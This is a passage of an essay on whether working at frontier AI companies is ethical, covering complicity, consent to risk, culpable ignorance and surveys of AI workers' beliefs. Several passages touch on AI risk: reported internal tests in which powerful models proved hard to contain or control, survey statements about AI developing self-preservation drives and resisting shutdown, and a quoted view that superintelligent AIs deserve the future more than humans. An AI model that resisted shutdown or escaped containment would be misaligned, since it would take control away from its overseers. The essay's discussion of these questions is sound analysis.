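Williams objected most to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, George's duty to make weapons grows stronger the keener his rival is. Williams thought it absurd to ask a man to drop a conviction he has built his life around because other people's plans mean that dropping it would lead to a better outcome. He called this an attack on George's integrity. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what the objection is, as Venkatesh notes in a doctoral thesis that defends utilitarianism against it.

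On any reading, the objection depends on what George already believes, so integrity can count against a job for one person and in favour of the same job for another. An engineer who sees nothing wrong with more powerful AI betrays no conviction by joining a frontier AI company. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe might betray her convictions by staying out.

Williams also accepted that consequences sometimes decide what a person should do. In his companion story, a traveller called Jim meets an army captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot the other, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams thought that Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. Someone who joins an AI company to prevent a catastrophe may feel that she is in Jim's position, but unlike him, she doesn't know whether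 her work will save anyone, and the people at risk haven't asked her to do it.

### What makes someone complicit

Complicity depends much less on a person's own commitments. Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin gave a detailed account of it in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their 2017 summary of the book, of the same title, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits.

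To be complicit in a wrong, a person must contribute to it voluntarily. She must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. She doesn't have to want it to happen. If she hands Sam a match knowing that he will use it to kill someone, she is complicit even if she meant only to give him a match.

Lepora and Goodin disagree here with the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who treats the intention to take part as central. Kutz holds people responsible for what they join in, whether or not their joining makes a causal difference. His view is the most direct defence of the idea that George should refuse. Lepora and Goodin do require a contribution, but a replaceable person can still make one. If George takes the job, he contributes by doing the research, though his contribution is less essential because his rival would otherwise have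 done it.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, puts their view of blame into a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the person acted and how much she knew or should have known. Badness is how wrong the main act is. Contribution covers, among other things, how essential her part was, how close it came to the harm and whether anyone can undo it. Shared purpose is how far she wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit, but he has no choice, so his responsibility and his blame are both zero.

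The formula gives only the blame a person would deserve if nothing else counted. A complicit act can still be right overall. In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and Millum (2011) consider a surgeon whom the state asks to amputate a prisoner's limb as a punishment. If she refuses, an untrained official may do it in the public square without anaesthetic, so she might be right to agree even though agreeing would make her complicit.

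Lepora and Millum also compare George, who takes the job as a last resort to pay his bills, with an imaginary Henry, who takes it because he wants chemical weapons to work better. They think George acts better. But when they discuss doctors, they say that profit or promotion is no justification for helping torturers. An engineer whom a frontier AI company wants to hire can usually find another good job, so she can't claim George's financial need, and a large share award doesn't help justify her choice.

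### Three jobs at one company

All of this applies only if the company is doing something wrong. Suppose it wrongs people by racing to build a system that could kill them.

A pretraining researcher contributes a great deal, because her improvements go straight into the more powerful model and are hard to take back once rivals learn of them. She may even be more than complicit. Lepora and Goodin reserve complicity for people who help with someone else's wrong, and treat those who carry it out together as principals. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* counts a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm as a contributor to its later misuse. But it says that consultants commit the wrong themselves when they install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The pretraining researcher is like the consultants if building the dangerous model is already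 wrong, and more like the algorithm researcher if the wrong lies in a later decision to release it.

A salesperson is further from the harm. His contracts help pay for the next model's chips, but so do thousands of other contracts, and he may care more about his commission than about superintelligence. A safety researcher does not share the aim of racing, and much of her work reduces the danger. She still contributes to it if her methods make the product more attractive or her reputation helps the company recruit, and she knows better than almost anyone what could go wrong.

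With invented scores, and badness set at 10 for all three, the formula gives this result:

| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining researcher who wants to win the race | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 8 |
| Salesperson who has barely thought about the risk | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Safety researcher | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |

The safety researcher scores worse than the salesperson only because she understands what she is part of. If he knew as much as she does, his score would rise to 3. The formula leaves out the good she does, which could far outweigh a score of 2, so the result may be less unfair to her than it looks. Lepora and Goodin would object only if she claimed that her good intentions meant there was nothing for that good to outweigh.

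Their account also covers a great many people. A bakery owner who subscribes to Claude also helps pay for the next model, and if she has read the warnings, she may meet every condition for complicity. A charge that applies to most of a company's customers can't by itself show that anyone should turn down a job there. Lepora and Goodin do distinguish between taking part in a project and contributing to it from outside, as a donor to a Scout troop does. Employees take part, so they have more to answer for than customers.

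The theory fits AI less neatly than it fits torture. A torturer means to hurt someone, but no frontier AI company wants its models to kill anyone, so any wrong would have to lie in exposing people to the risk that they will.

### Risk without permission

Carlsmith, the philosopher who moved to Anthropic in late 2025, thinks the technology that Anthropic and similar companies are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human. He adds in a footnote that, ideally, no single government or international project would be in that position either.

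The objection is partly about who decides. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her, even if the operation would probably save her life. If the catastrophic-potential view is right, staff at AI companies are helping to expose about eight billion people to a risk of death, and most of them have never had a chance to refuse.

One reply is that the people put at risk also stand to gain. AI might cure their diseases and make them richer, so the risk could be worth taking for each of them. About 0.75% of the population dies each year. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise prevents a tenth of all later deaths, an average person would need about 140 years of that benefit to make up for the risk, counting only the chance of dying. If AI otherwise prevented every death, she would need about 14 years.

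Those averages leave out a disagreement that no calculation can settle. A man dying of cancer might gladly accept a 10% risk for the chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child might not. An engineer who accepts the risk because the average comes out well has chosen for both families. Carlsmith doesn't think the average does come out well. He argues that even a selfish person who cared only about the near future would probably do better to wait a few years while researchers learned more about safety. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it otherwise.

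A more promising reply is that a company that obeys the law has the public's permission, because elected governments accept some risks on everyone's behalf. Nobody asks each resident before an airport opens nearby, for example. But California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a model's level of risk first, and Californians are only about one in 200 of the people exposed. The companies also lobby over the rules, which weakens any claim that the public set the terms. Public bodies with the power to say no, preferably in more than one country, would answer most of the objection. Staff who want public bodies to have that power can say so, even when their employer would rather they didn't.

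Defenders of AI companies can also point to driving. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and if imposing such a risk always required consent, nobody could drive. So imposing a risk without consent can't always be wrong. We accept driving because the risk from each trip is tiny, most people benefit from the roads, and courts can make careless drivers pay damages.

The comparison therefore depends on how large the risk from AI is. If we divide the expected deaths equally among 5,300 employees, roughly Anthropic's number, a 10% chance of extinction gives each employee a share of about 150,000 deaths. That share falls below one death only if the chance of extinction is under about one in 1.5 million. The share measures an employee's part in what the staff do together, which is what someone worried about complicity wants to know. It doesn't measure what would change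 if she left, which may be very little.

For a person who thinks extinction is practically impossible, working on AI may well be like driving, but the comparison fails for someone who puts the chance at 10%, or even 0.1%. It also fails because a car crash, unlike extinction, leaves survivors who can sue the driver and change the law. And drivers have to pass a test and obey speed limits, so the comparison supports licensing AI development as much as allowing it.

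### What sincere belief excuses

Two engineers at the same AI company may write similar code, though one thinks AI is ordinary software and the other thinks it may kill everyone. If the danger is real, both contribute to it about equally. But only the second engineer could be reckless, because recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and the first, who may simply be mistaken, doesn't know of any risk.

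In 2025, commenters on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares's post on the forum LessWrong, argued about how far such a mistake excuses someone. One wanted the public to stigmatise people who work in the AI industry and to call them evil when they do evil things. An Anthropic employee who does capabilities work replied that working at an AI company takes a smaller failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though it can have much worse effects. The employee thought their own work reduced extinction risk on balance, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at around 25%.

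The commenter called this special pleading, because tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. They thought AI workers feel morally superior mainly because campaigners have spent decades stigmatising tobacco and haven't yet done the same to AI.

On those figures, a 0.1% chance of extinction means as many expected deaths as tobacco causes in a year, and a 10% chance means as many as it causes in a century. But the employee had already granted that AI's effects could be worse. How the two workers compare in character depends on what each can honestly believe. Nobody at a cigarette company today can reasonably doubt that smoking kills, while informed people such as Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the case for an AI catastrophe and found it speculative.

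The employee then accepted that anyone who shared the commenter's view of the danger and still took a typical job at an AI company would show a worse failure of character than a tobacco worker. They also accepted that accusing AI staff of negligence or wilful ignorance was reasonable. By then the two sides disagreed less about ethics than about how dangerous AI is and how hard AI workers have tried to find out.

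Ignorance is no excuse when a person is to blame for it. Lepora and Goodin ask what she "could and should have known", meaning facts she was able to find out and that were worth the time and effort. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply this to fertility clinics that sell extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A doctor who promotes a treatment without learning that it doesn't work is wilfully ignorant if any competent specialist would know, but not if the manufacturer hid the bad results.

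An AI engineer whose chief executive talks publicly about the danger can't claim she wasn't warned. She should read the arguments, including those from people who disagree with her employer. If she studies them carefully and still concludes that AI is a normal technology, she may be wrong without being to blame. She also can't be blamed for not knowing facts that her company hides from her. It is more suspicious if she stops reading when the arguments start to threaten her job.

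Without some rule about culpable ignorance, the people who think hardest about the danger would deserve the most blame, and everyone else would have a reason to avoid learning about it. Even people who were innocently ignorant may have duties once they learn the truth. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion compared AI staff with people who work hard for a company and then discover that it is a scam. Such employees may not deserve blame for joining, but they should help the customers who lost their savings.

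Someone who already thinks AI may kill everyone needs a reason strong enough to justify taking part. She might expect to reduce the danger by more than she adds to it, and she should be able to say how. The Anthropic employee who gave the 25% figure is at least candid, but is accepting a one-in-four chance of doing immense harm based on a judgement that nobody can check. Carlsmith is also candid in saying that Anthropic has no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that everyone who works there should face the risk directly. One reader replied that his post read like a full justification for not taking the job, and that he could have campaigned for an international treaty instead.

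### Duties that remain if AI is normal

If the normal-technology view is right, the consent objection and the charge of complicity in a possible extinction are both much weaker. Employees still have the duties of people in any powerful industry.

Honesty is the most general of these. Stanbury and colleagues think a doctor must speak out if her clinic knowingly gives patients misleading success rates. In a less clear-cut case, a doctor never uses dubious treatments but says nothing while colleagues do. They think he still has some responsibility to act, even though he contributes nothing to the harm. A salesperson at an AI company is in much the same position if he knows that colleagues are promising hospitals accuracy that the model reaches only in internal tests. He could act without heroics by challenging the claim, refusing to repeat it, or at least saying openly what is wrong and why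 he is staying.

An engineer's duty to protect privacy becomes stronger as they learn more about the customer. Lepora and Millum describe two psychologists who write notes on a prisoner, knowing that torturers will read them. One records only that he has an anxiety disorder, the other that he is terrified of spiders. Both notes are accurate, but the second is far more useful to the torturers. In the same way, an engineer who adapts a model to search one government's phone records for dissidents does more harm than one who improves the model's general ability to search text, even if the second engineer's work is harder.

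Employees of an AI company also have duties to other workers. The company owes fair pay and decent conditions to the people who rate its models' answers. Its duty to a junior programmer whom a customer no longer needs is less clear. Firms have always replaced workers with machines, and most people don't think this is wrong in itself. But if the customer dismissed her because a salesperson exaggerated what the model could do, the salesperson has wronged both her and the customer.

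Military work raises George's problem again. He objected to the laboratory's weapons, though he never claimed that the laboratory threatened the whole human race, and its chemistry may have been quite ordinary. An engineer who thinks AI is a normal technology still has to decide whether to help an army choose its targets. She may be glad to help if she thinks that army defends people who need defending, and otherwise she can refuse for the same reason George did.

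## What surveys and interviews show about the beliefs of AI workers

If engineers' beliefs affect how much blame they deserve for their work, it matters how many people at frontier AI companies think that work could end in catastrophe. There is little direct evidence. Most surveys question AI researchers in general, many of whom work at universities. Anthropic has questioned its own staff, but mainly about what AI will be able to do. The remaining evidence comes from insiders' guesses, off-the-record interviews and people who talk to reporters.

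### Tool or agent

Severin Field, a fellow on a research programme in Cambridge, studied why AI experts disagree so widely about "P(doom)", slang for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and analysed answers from 111, about one in ten. Most had published at the NeurIPS conference, but Field also approached around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the same fellowship.

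Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did safety research. The exact percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. With a total of 86, 14 people would be from industry and eight from safety research. Field does not separate staff at frontier AI companies from other engineers.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers tended to form two patterns. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were also more likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and they wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this view AI as a controllable tool. In the opposite pattern, AI as an uncontrollable agent, people who believed that advanced AI will develop drives for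 self-preservation and control also tended to believe that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
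| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers gave very different answers from everyone else. The gap between academics and people in industry is too small to mean much. Only 14 people were from industry, and if one of them had switched from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" on whether people overstate the risks, the gap on that question would have almost closed.

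The two patterns of answers don't divide respondents into two camps. Most of the averages for academics and industry are close to 3, the neutral answer. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least one respondent in five agreed with both. Those answers can be consistent, because someone can think a danger is real and also think that the loudest people exaggerate it.

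Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an intelligent system will tend to seek things like its own survival whatever its final goal, because survival helps with almost any goal. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but the results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.) Another was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Among people familiar with that term, 15% thought we could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

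Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The survey supports this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety, and some of the correlation probably comes from professional safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and chose the field. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could say that their fear comes from not knowing enough engineering.

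The survey included a small experiment in which Field gave each person one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. People were a little more concerned after reading, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had caused it. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a good introduction should help, but five minutes of reading is a very weak test of that.

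### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has asked published AI researchers for probabilities, which agreement with a statement doesn't provide. The 2016 survey received 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. The rate fell to 17% in 2022, when 738 people answered, and to 15% in 2023, when a much wider mailing brought in 2,778 replies.

All three surveys asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% in each survey, but respondents disagreed a lot. Field summarises the most recent survey as finding that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

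The wording of the questions affected the answers enough that small differences should be treated with caution. In 2023 some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first, but the median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

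These surveys are now mostly useful as history. The last one took place in 2023, before frontier AI companies released most of the systems they now sell, and the respondents were people who had published papers rather than employees of any particular kind of company.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a different method, a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each kind of AI risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

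"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. The estimate for deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. If companies and governments made sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the dangers, both estimates fell to about 12%. The estimate for AI misalignment fell by eight points to 9%, and none fell below 5%.

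Those numbers are alarmingly high for a five-year period, partly because a disaster can meet the definition without killing anyone. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, and a cyberattack could do the same with no deaths. The 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false or misleading information is easier to understand as a forecast of financial or political harm than of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%. Adding up the 18 risks would also be a mistake, since one disaster could count under several of them.

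The choice of experts probably raised the numbers as well. They were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and they rated only the dangers they knew most about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Two years at either an AI research laboratory or a think tank was enough to qualify, so the panel's views can't be treated as those of company staff.

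The panel came much closer to agreement on responsibility. It rated the developers of general-purpose AI, a group that includes the frontier AI companies, as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks. It gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings. It judged users and the wider public to be the most exposed to the risks but at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. One expert compared this with social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

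The rating combined who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm, so it doesn't measure blame alone. A company could score highly mainly because nobody else can retrain its models. Still, most of these experts would disagree with an employee who says that safety is only the government's job.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, is the closest thing to a survey of belief inside a frontier AI company. In August, the researchers asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

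| Question | American public | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

(The questions about work went to people with jobs, and the figure of 26% covers only those who already use AI at work.)

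The two groups had similar opinions about what AI can do now. That is a little surprising if, as the Axios column suggested, insiders and outsiders disagree because they are looking at different systems. Perhaps the employees answered about models that anyone can buy. Or perhaps the main difference is that employees are more confident the recent pace of progress will continue, and they have more reason to be after seeing several generations of models from inside the companies.

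*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a second Anthropic report from the same day, according to which AI agents at the company now work six times as many hours as its human employees. People surrounded by that much automation might well expect AI to take over most of their work.

The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median employee's beliefs implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual rate, so the model seems to predict high growth even from fairly modest expectations. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. Those beliefs call for particular caution, because people in METR's research overestimated how much AI had helped them.

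Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff expect more automation than the other group, but they don't seem any more inclined to believe that it would leave everyone employed.

The headline findings are about ability, work and the economy, so they don't show how many AI workers expect a catastrophe. An employee who expects AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, may be very optimistic about its effects. Someone could also fear a catastrophe without expecting AI to make great discoveries, since a model could help a person spread a known disease. To learn about catastrophic risk from these findings, we would have to know what staff think such capable systems would do and whether they think people could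 stop them.

The 1,334 respondents were about a quarter of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at the time. About 1,214 of them (91%) expected a Nobel-level discovery, so the share among all employees could be anywhere from 23% to 98%, depending on how the others would have answered. Both extremes are very unlikely, but employees who find AI exciting may have been more willing to fill in a survey about its future. Respondents were also answering their employer's questions a few months before its shares began trading, and many of them owned shares.

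Surveys beyond Anthropic find a similar split over how fast AI will spread. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10%. Despite expecting faster adoption, the experts were much more optimistic than the public. 73% of them were positive about AI's future effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and 84% were positive about its effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the public.

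### What insiders say about OpenAI

None of the studies above is a representative survey of staff at several frontier AI companies. To run one, researchers would need a random sample from each company's staff list and a guarantee of anonymity that an employee with unvested shares would trust. They would also need to ask about a definite outcome and date, such as the chance that AI kills more than a billion people before 2050. Outsiders don't have the staff lists, and companies have little reason to publish alarming results. Anthropic's results can't be generalized to other companies, because companies attract different people. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, has contrasted its staff with OpenAI's.

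The evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from estimates by people who have worked there. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, wrote in 2022 that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. He thought more had joined to reduce risk of some kind, or because of the other principles in OpenAI's charter. These were his impressions, written before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was a small fraction of its present size.

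A critic parodied Hilton's post by remarking that most employees of the cigarette company Philip Morris did not join to reduce the harm from smoking. The parody was unfair to Hilton, who was correcting outsiders' impressions of OpenAI and wasn't boasting. But it does show that employees' reasons for joining a company are little evidence of how dangerous they think its work is. Few people anywhere take a job mainly to prevent a disaster, and an engineer who joined for interesting work might still think one is quite likely.

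In the same discussion, a former OpenAI employee described what people there commonly believed. Many thought that better chips and research elsewhere would largely determine when dangerous AI arrived, so who built it and how mattered more than whether OpenAI hurried. They had thought about catastrophe, but they tended to worry less than outside safety researchers about AI pursuing the wrong goals and more about conflict between countries.

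Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, later gave a plainer explanation. Somebody had called it insane that the heads of AI companies warn of human extinction while most of their staff don't take them seriously. Gao thought this was pretty normal. For most people, "their job is just a job", and they also care about money, pleasant colleagues and their families. Gao doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year Gao had been there, which makes a shared outlook very hard to maintain.

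As someone pointed out in reply, the comparison with drones is weak because delivery drones won't kill the people who work on them, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would also affect OpenAI's staff. Another participant answered that people can be affected by something without having an opinion about it, let alone acting on one. That seems right, and most people's attitude to nuclear war is an example.

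If Gao is right, dividing staff into those who see AI as a normal technology and those who see it as potentially catastrophic would misrepresent many of them. An engineer who has never thought much about superintelligence treats AI as a normal technology at work, without believing that it is one in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. If a researcher asked her for the chance that AI causes human extinction, she might say 5% because it sounds reasonable, then give a different answer a week later.

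### Jasmine Sun's interviews

Interviews can get closer to how people like this think. The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time at the AI industry's parties and conferences in San Francisco, in what she calls an "anthropology of disruption". *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) is a long conversation with her, recorded that June. For her "AI ethnographies", Sun talks off the record for an hour with a researcher from a frontier AI company, who may be a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, and asks for their broad views about AI.

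That makes researchers more likely to be candid, since they can say things that would annoy an employer or frighten a customer. But nobody else can check the interviews, and Sun's "almost everyone" refers only to the people she talked to. People who agree to spend an hour discussing the future of humanity with a journalist are probably more interested in the subject than the colleagues Gao described.

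Sun asked her interviewees what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They thought it was a scary time and that there wouldn't be many jobs left for someone like that. Sun found a quiet consensus that mass job losses would come within a few years.

The experts in Stanford HAI's figures seem far less worried, and only 39% expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Both findings could be accurate. A researcher can expect a few painful years and then a recovery, and people at frontier AI companies may expect faster change than other experts do. People may also be gloomier in private than on a questionnaire.

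Sun heard several reasons for continuing their work. Many researchers sincerely believe that AI could cure every disease and make everyone rich, which would justify a difficult transition. Many also think that someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, so they should be at the frontier, where they can influence the result. Some want money. They think that if AI makes most people's labour worthless, owning part of it will keep them and their children out of what the industry calls the "permanent underclass".

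An employee with the last of these motives wants the money because she fears what AI will do, which reverses the usual idea of golden handcuffs. She may believe all her company's warnings and conclude that she needs more shares. So even if a survey found that most employees expected enormous disruption, that wouldn't show that they worked there to prevent it.

Sun also met a few influential people who didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. At one conference workshop, a man told her that while everyone else was worried about what would happen to humans, he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. He thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the companies, and some of those who hold it may not work at one. But it makes survey answers about losing control of AI harder to interpret,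 because someone who gives a high estimate may not mind if it happens.

Worrying about AI can also lower a person's social standing. Sun describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for a pessimist who would have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution. Founding a provocative company brings more prestige, as with Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all human labour. She thinks this matters mainly because talented people are so scarce, and young engineers will choose capabilities work over safety work if caution looks timid. Technical safety research has suffered less, in her view, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the dangers. She worries more about careers in policy and journalism, which also pay less.

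The stigma could distort what researchers learn about people's beliefs. An engineer who thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster may not say so at lunch, and her colleagues will then underestimate how many of them agree with her. At a company that prides itself on taking the danger seriously, people might instead hide their doubts about it. Anonymous surveys would reduce this distortion, but insiders' estimates such as Hilton's and Gao's are especially vulnerable to it because they depend on what colleagues say aloud.

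Yet Sun also says that for the past five years the frontier AI companies stressed risk in their messages to recruit top talent and investors. This is compatible with what she says about doomers, who want to slow down, because a company that warns of danger when hiring is still inviting engineers to help build the technology. Her remark is a well-connected reporter's judgement of the companies' motives, not a measure of how many people the warnings brought in. She adds that the old warnings are still on record, so people accuse the companies of flip-flopping when they now try to reassure the public.

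### Staff who doubt that their strongest models can be released

By November 2026, some of the worry had become more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described many employees at the two companies who no longer believed that the strongest internal models could ever be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found that models far more powerful than those they sold were hard to contain or control.

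Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

"Many employees" could mean almost any number. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes the article's opening, which describes its two dozen sources as familiar with the internal debates, so some may not have been employees. Even if all of them were, they would be about one in 400 of the more than 9,000 people who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. People who are content with their company's plans also have less reason to call a reporter. Still, two dozen sources across two rival companies are too many to dismiss as one unhappy team.

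The staff in Mills's report were worried about particular models that their own companies had built and tested, and they could prove right or wrong fairly soon. This makes their evidence different in kind from a survey answer about AI in 2050. Field's respondents were rating statements about hypothetical systems, which most of them had never had to think about at work.

The word "unsafe" doesn't make it entirely clear what they feared, though. Some may have worried that criminals would use a released model to break into banks, and others that the company couldn't contain the model even before anyone outside used it.

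## Whether a stated mission changes who takes a job

Nearly all of Anthropic's current staff joined after the company had publicly said it feared AI that nobody can control. The journalist Jasmine Sun thinks such warnings helped AI companies recruit, but the staff might have come anyway for the pay or the work. For more ordinary jobs, economists have separated these explanations by changing only what applicants read about an employer.

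### A few sentences about good causes

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The company offered up to 30 cents for a minute spent interpreting an image and asked workers to name the lowest pay they would accept. Before answering, 342 workers read about the company's gifts to charity and 92 did not. Workers had reason to answer honestly because the company then drew a wage at random and gave the task only to people who had agreed to work for that wage.

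Workers who had read about the gifts would accept 14.0 cents on average, and the others 15.8 cents, a gap that could be chance. The effect was clearest among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. They normally wanted about seven cents more than everyone else, but gave up most of that after reading the message.

A second experiment involved a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for freelancers. Among 79 applicants, those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, while the others bid $131. A few very high bids account for part of that gap, which shrinks to $33 after excluding the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusting for applicants' sex and experience.

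These workers may have asked for less because they expected the company to treat them well, rather than to support a good cause. In a survey after the Mechanical Turk task, those who took the charity programme as a sign that the company treated its workers well had asked for about four cents less than the rest. Someone working for a stranger online can't be sure of fair treatment, so even a selfish person has a reason to prefer an employer that seems generous.

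In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) studied who applies for a job. They founded a data-entry firm, advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities, and sent the 1,103 people who asked for details a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour. In about half the letters, they added four sentences explaining that some of the firm's clients were charities, such as ones helping poor children get an education, and that the firm charged these clients only what the work cost.

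| Share who applied | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary letter | 30% | 41% |
| Letter with the four sentences | 38% | 49% |

The four sentences raised applications by about eight percentage points, three-quarters as much as a $4 raise did. The paper's margin of error for this effect is under half a point, which is far too small for groups of this size. The usual calculation gives a margin of about six points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points.

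The firm then hired 170 of the applicants at random. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that those who had received the charity letter spent about 15% less time on each image, and they were slightly more accurate. With so few workers, this finding is less certain than the one about applications. The researchers calculated that a firm with more than 411 such workers could recover $1 million a year in social responsibility spending through better recruits alone. A company can therefore profit from advertising a mission whether or not its leaders believe in it.

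A mission can also backfire. Hedblom and colleagues cite work by John List and Fatemeh Momeni, who found that an employer's social responsibility led some employees to misbehave at work. One possible reason is moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. Other researchers, though, have found that workers lie less to a charitable employer.

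### Work that people think is wrong

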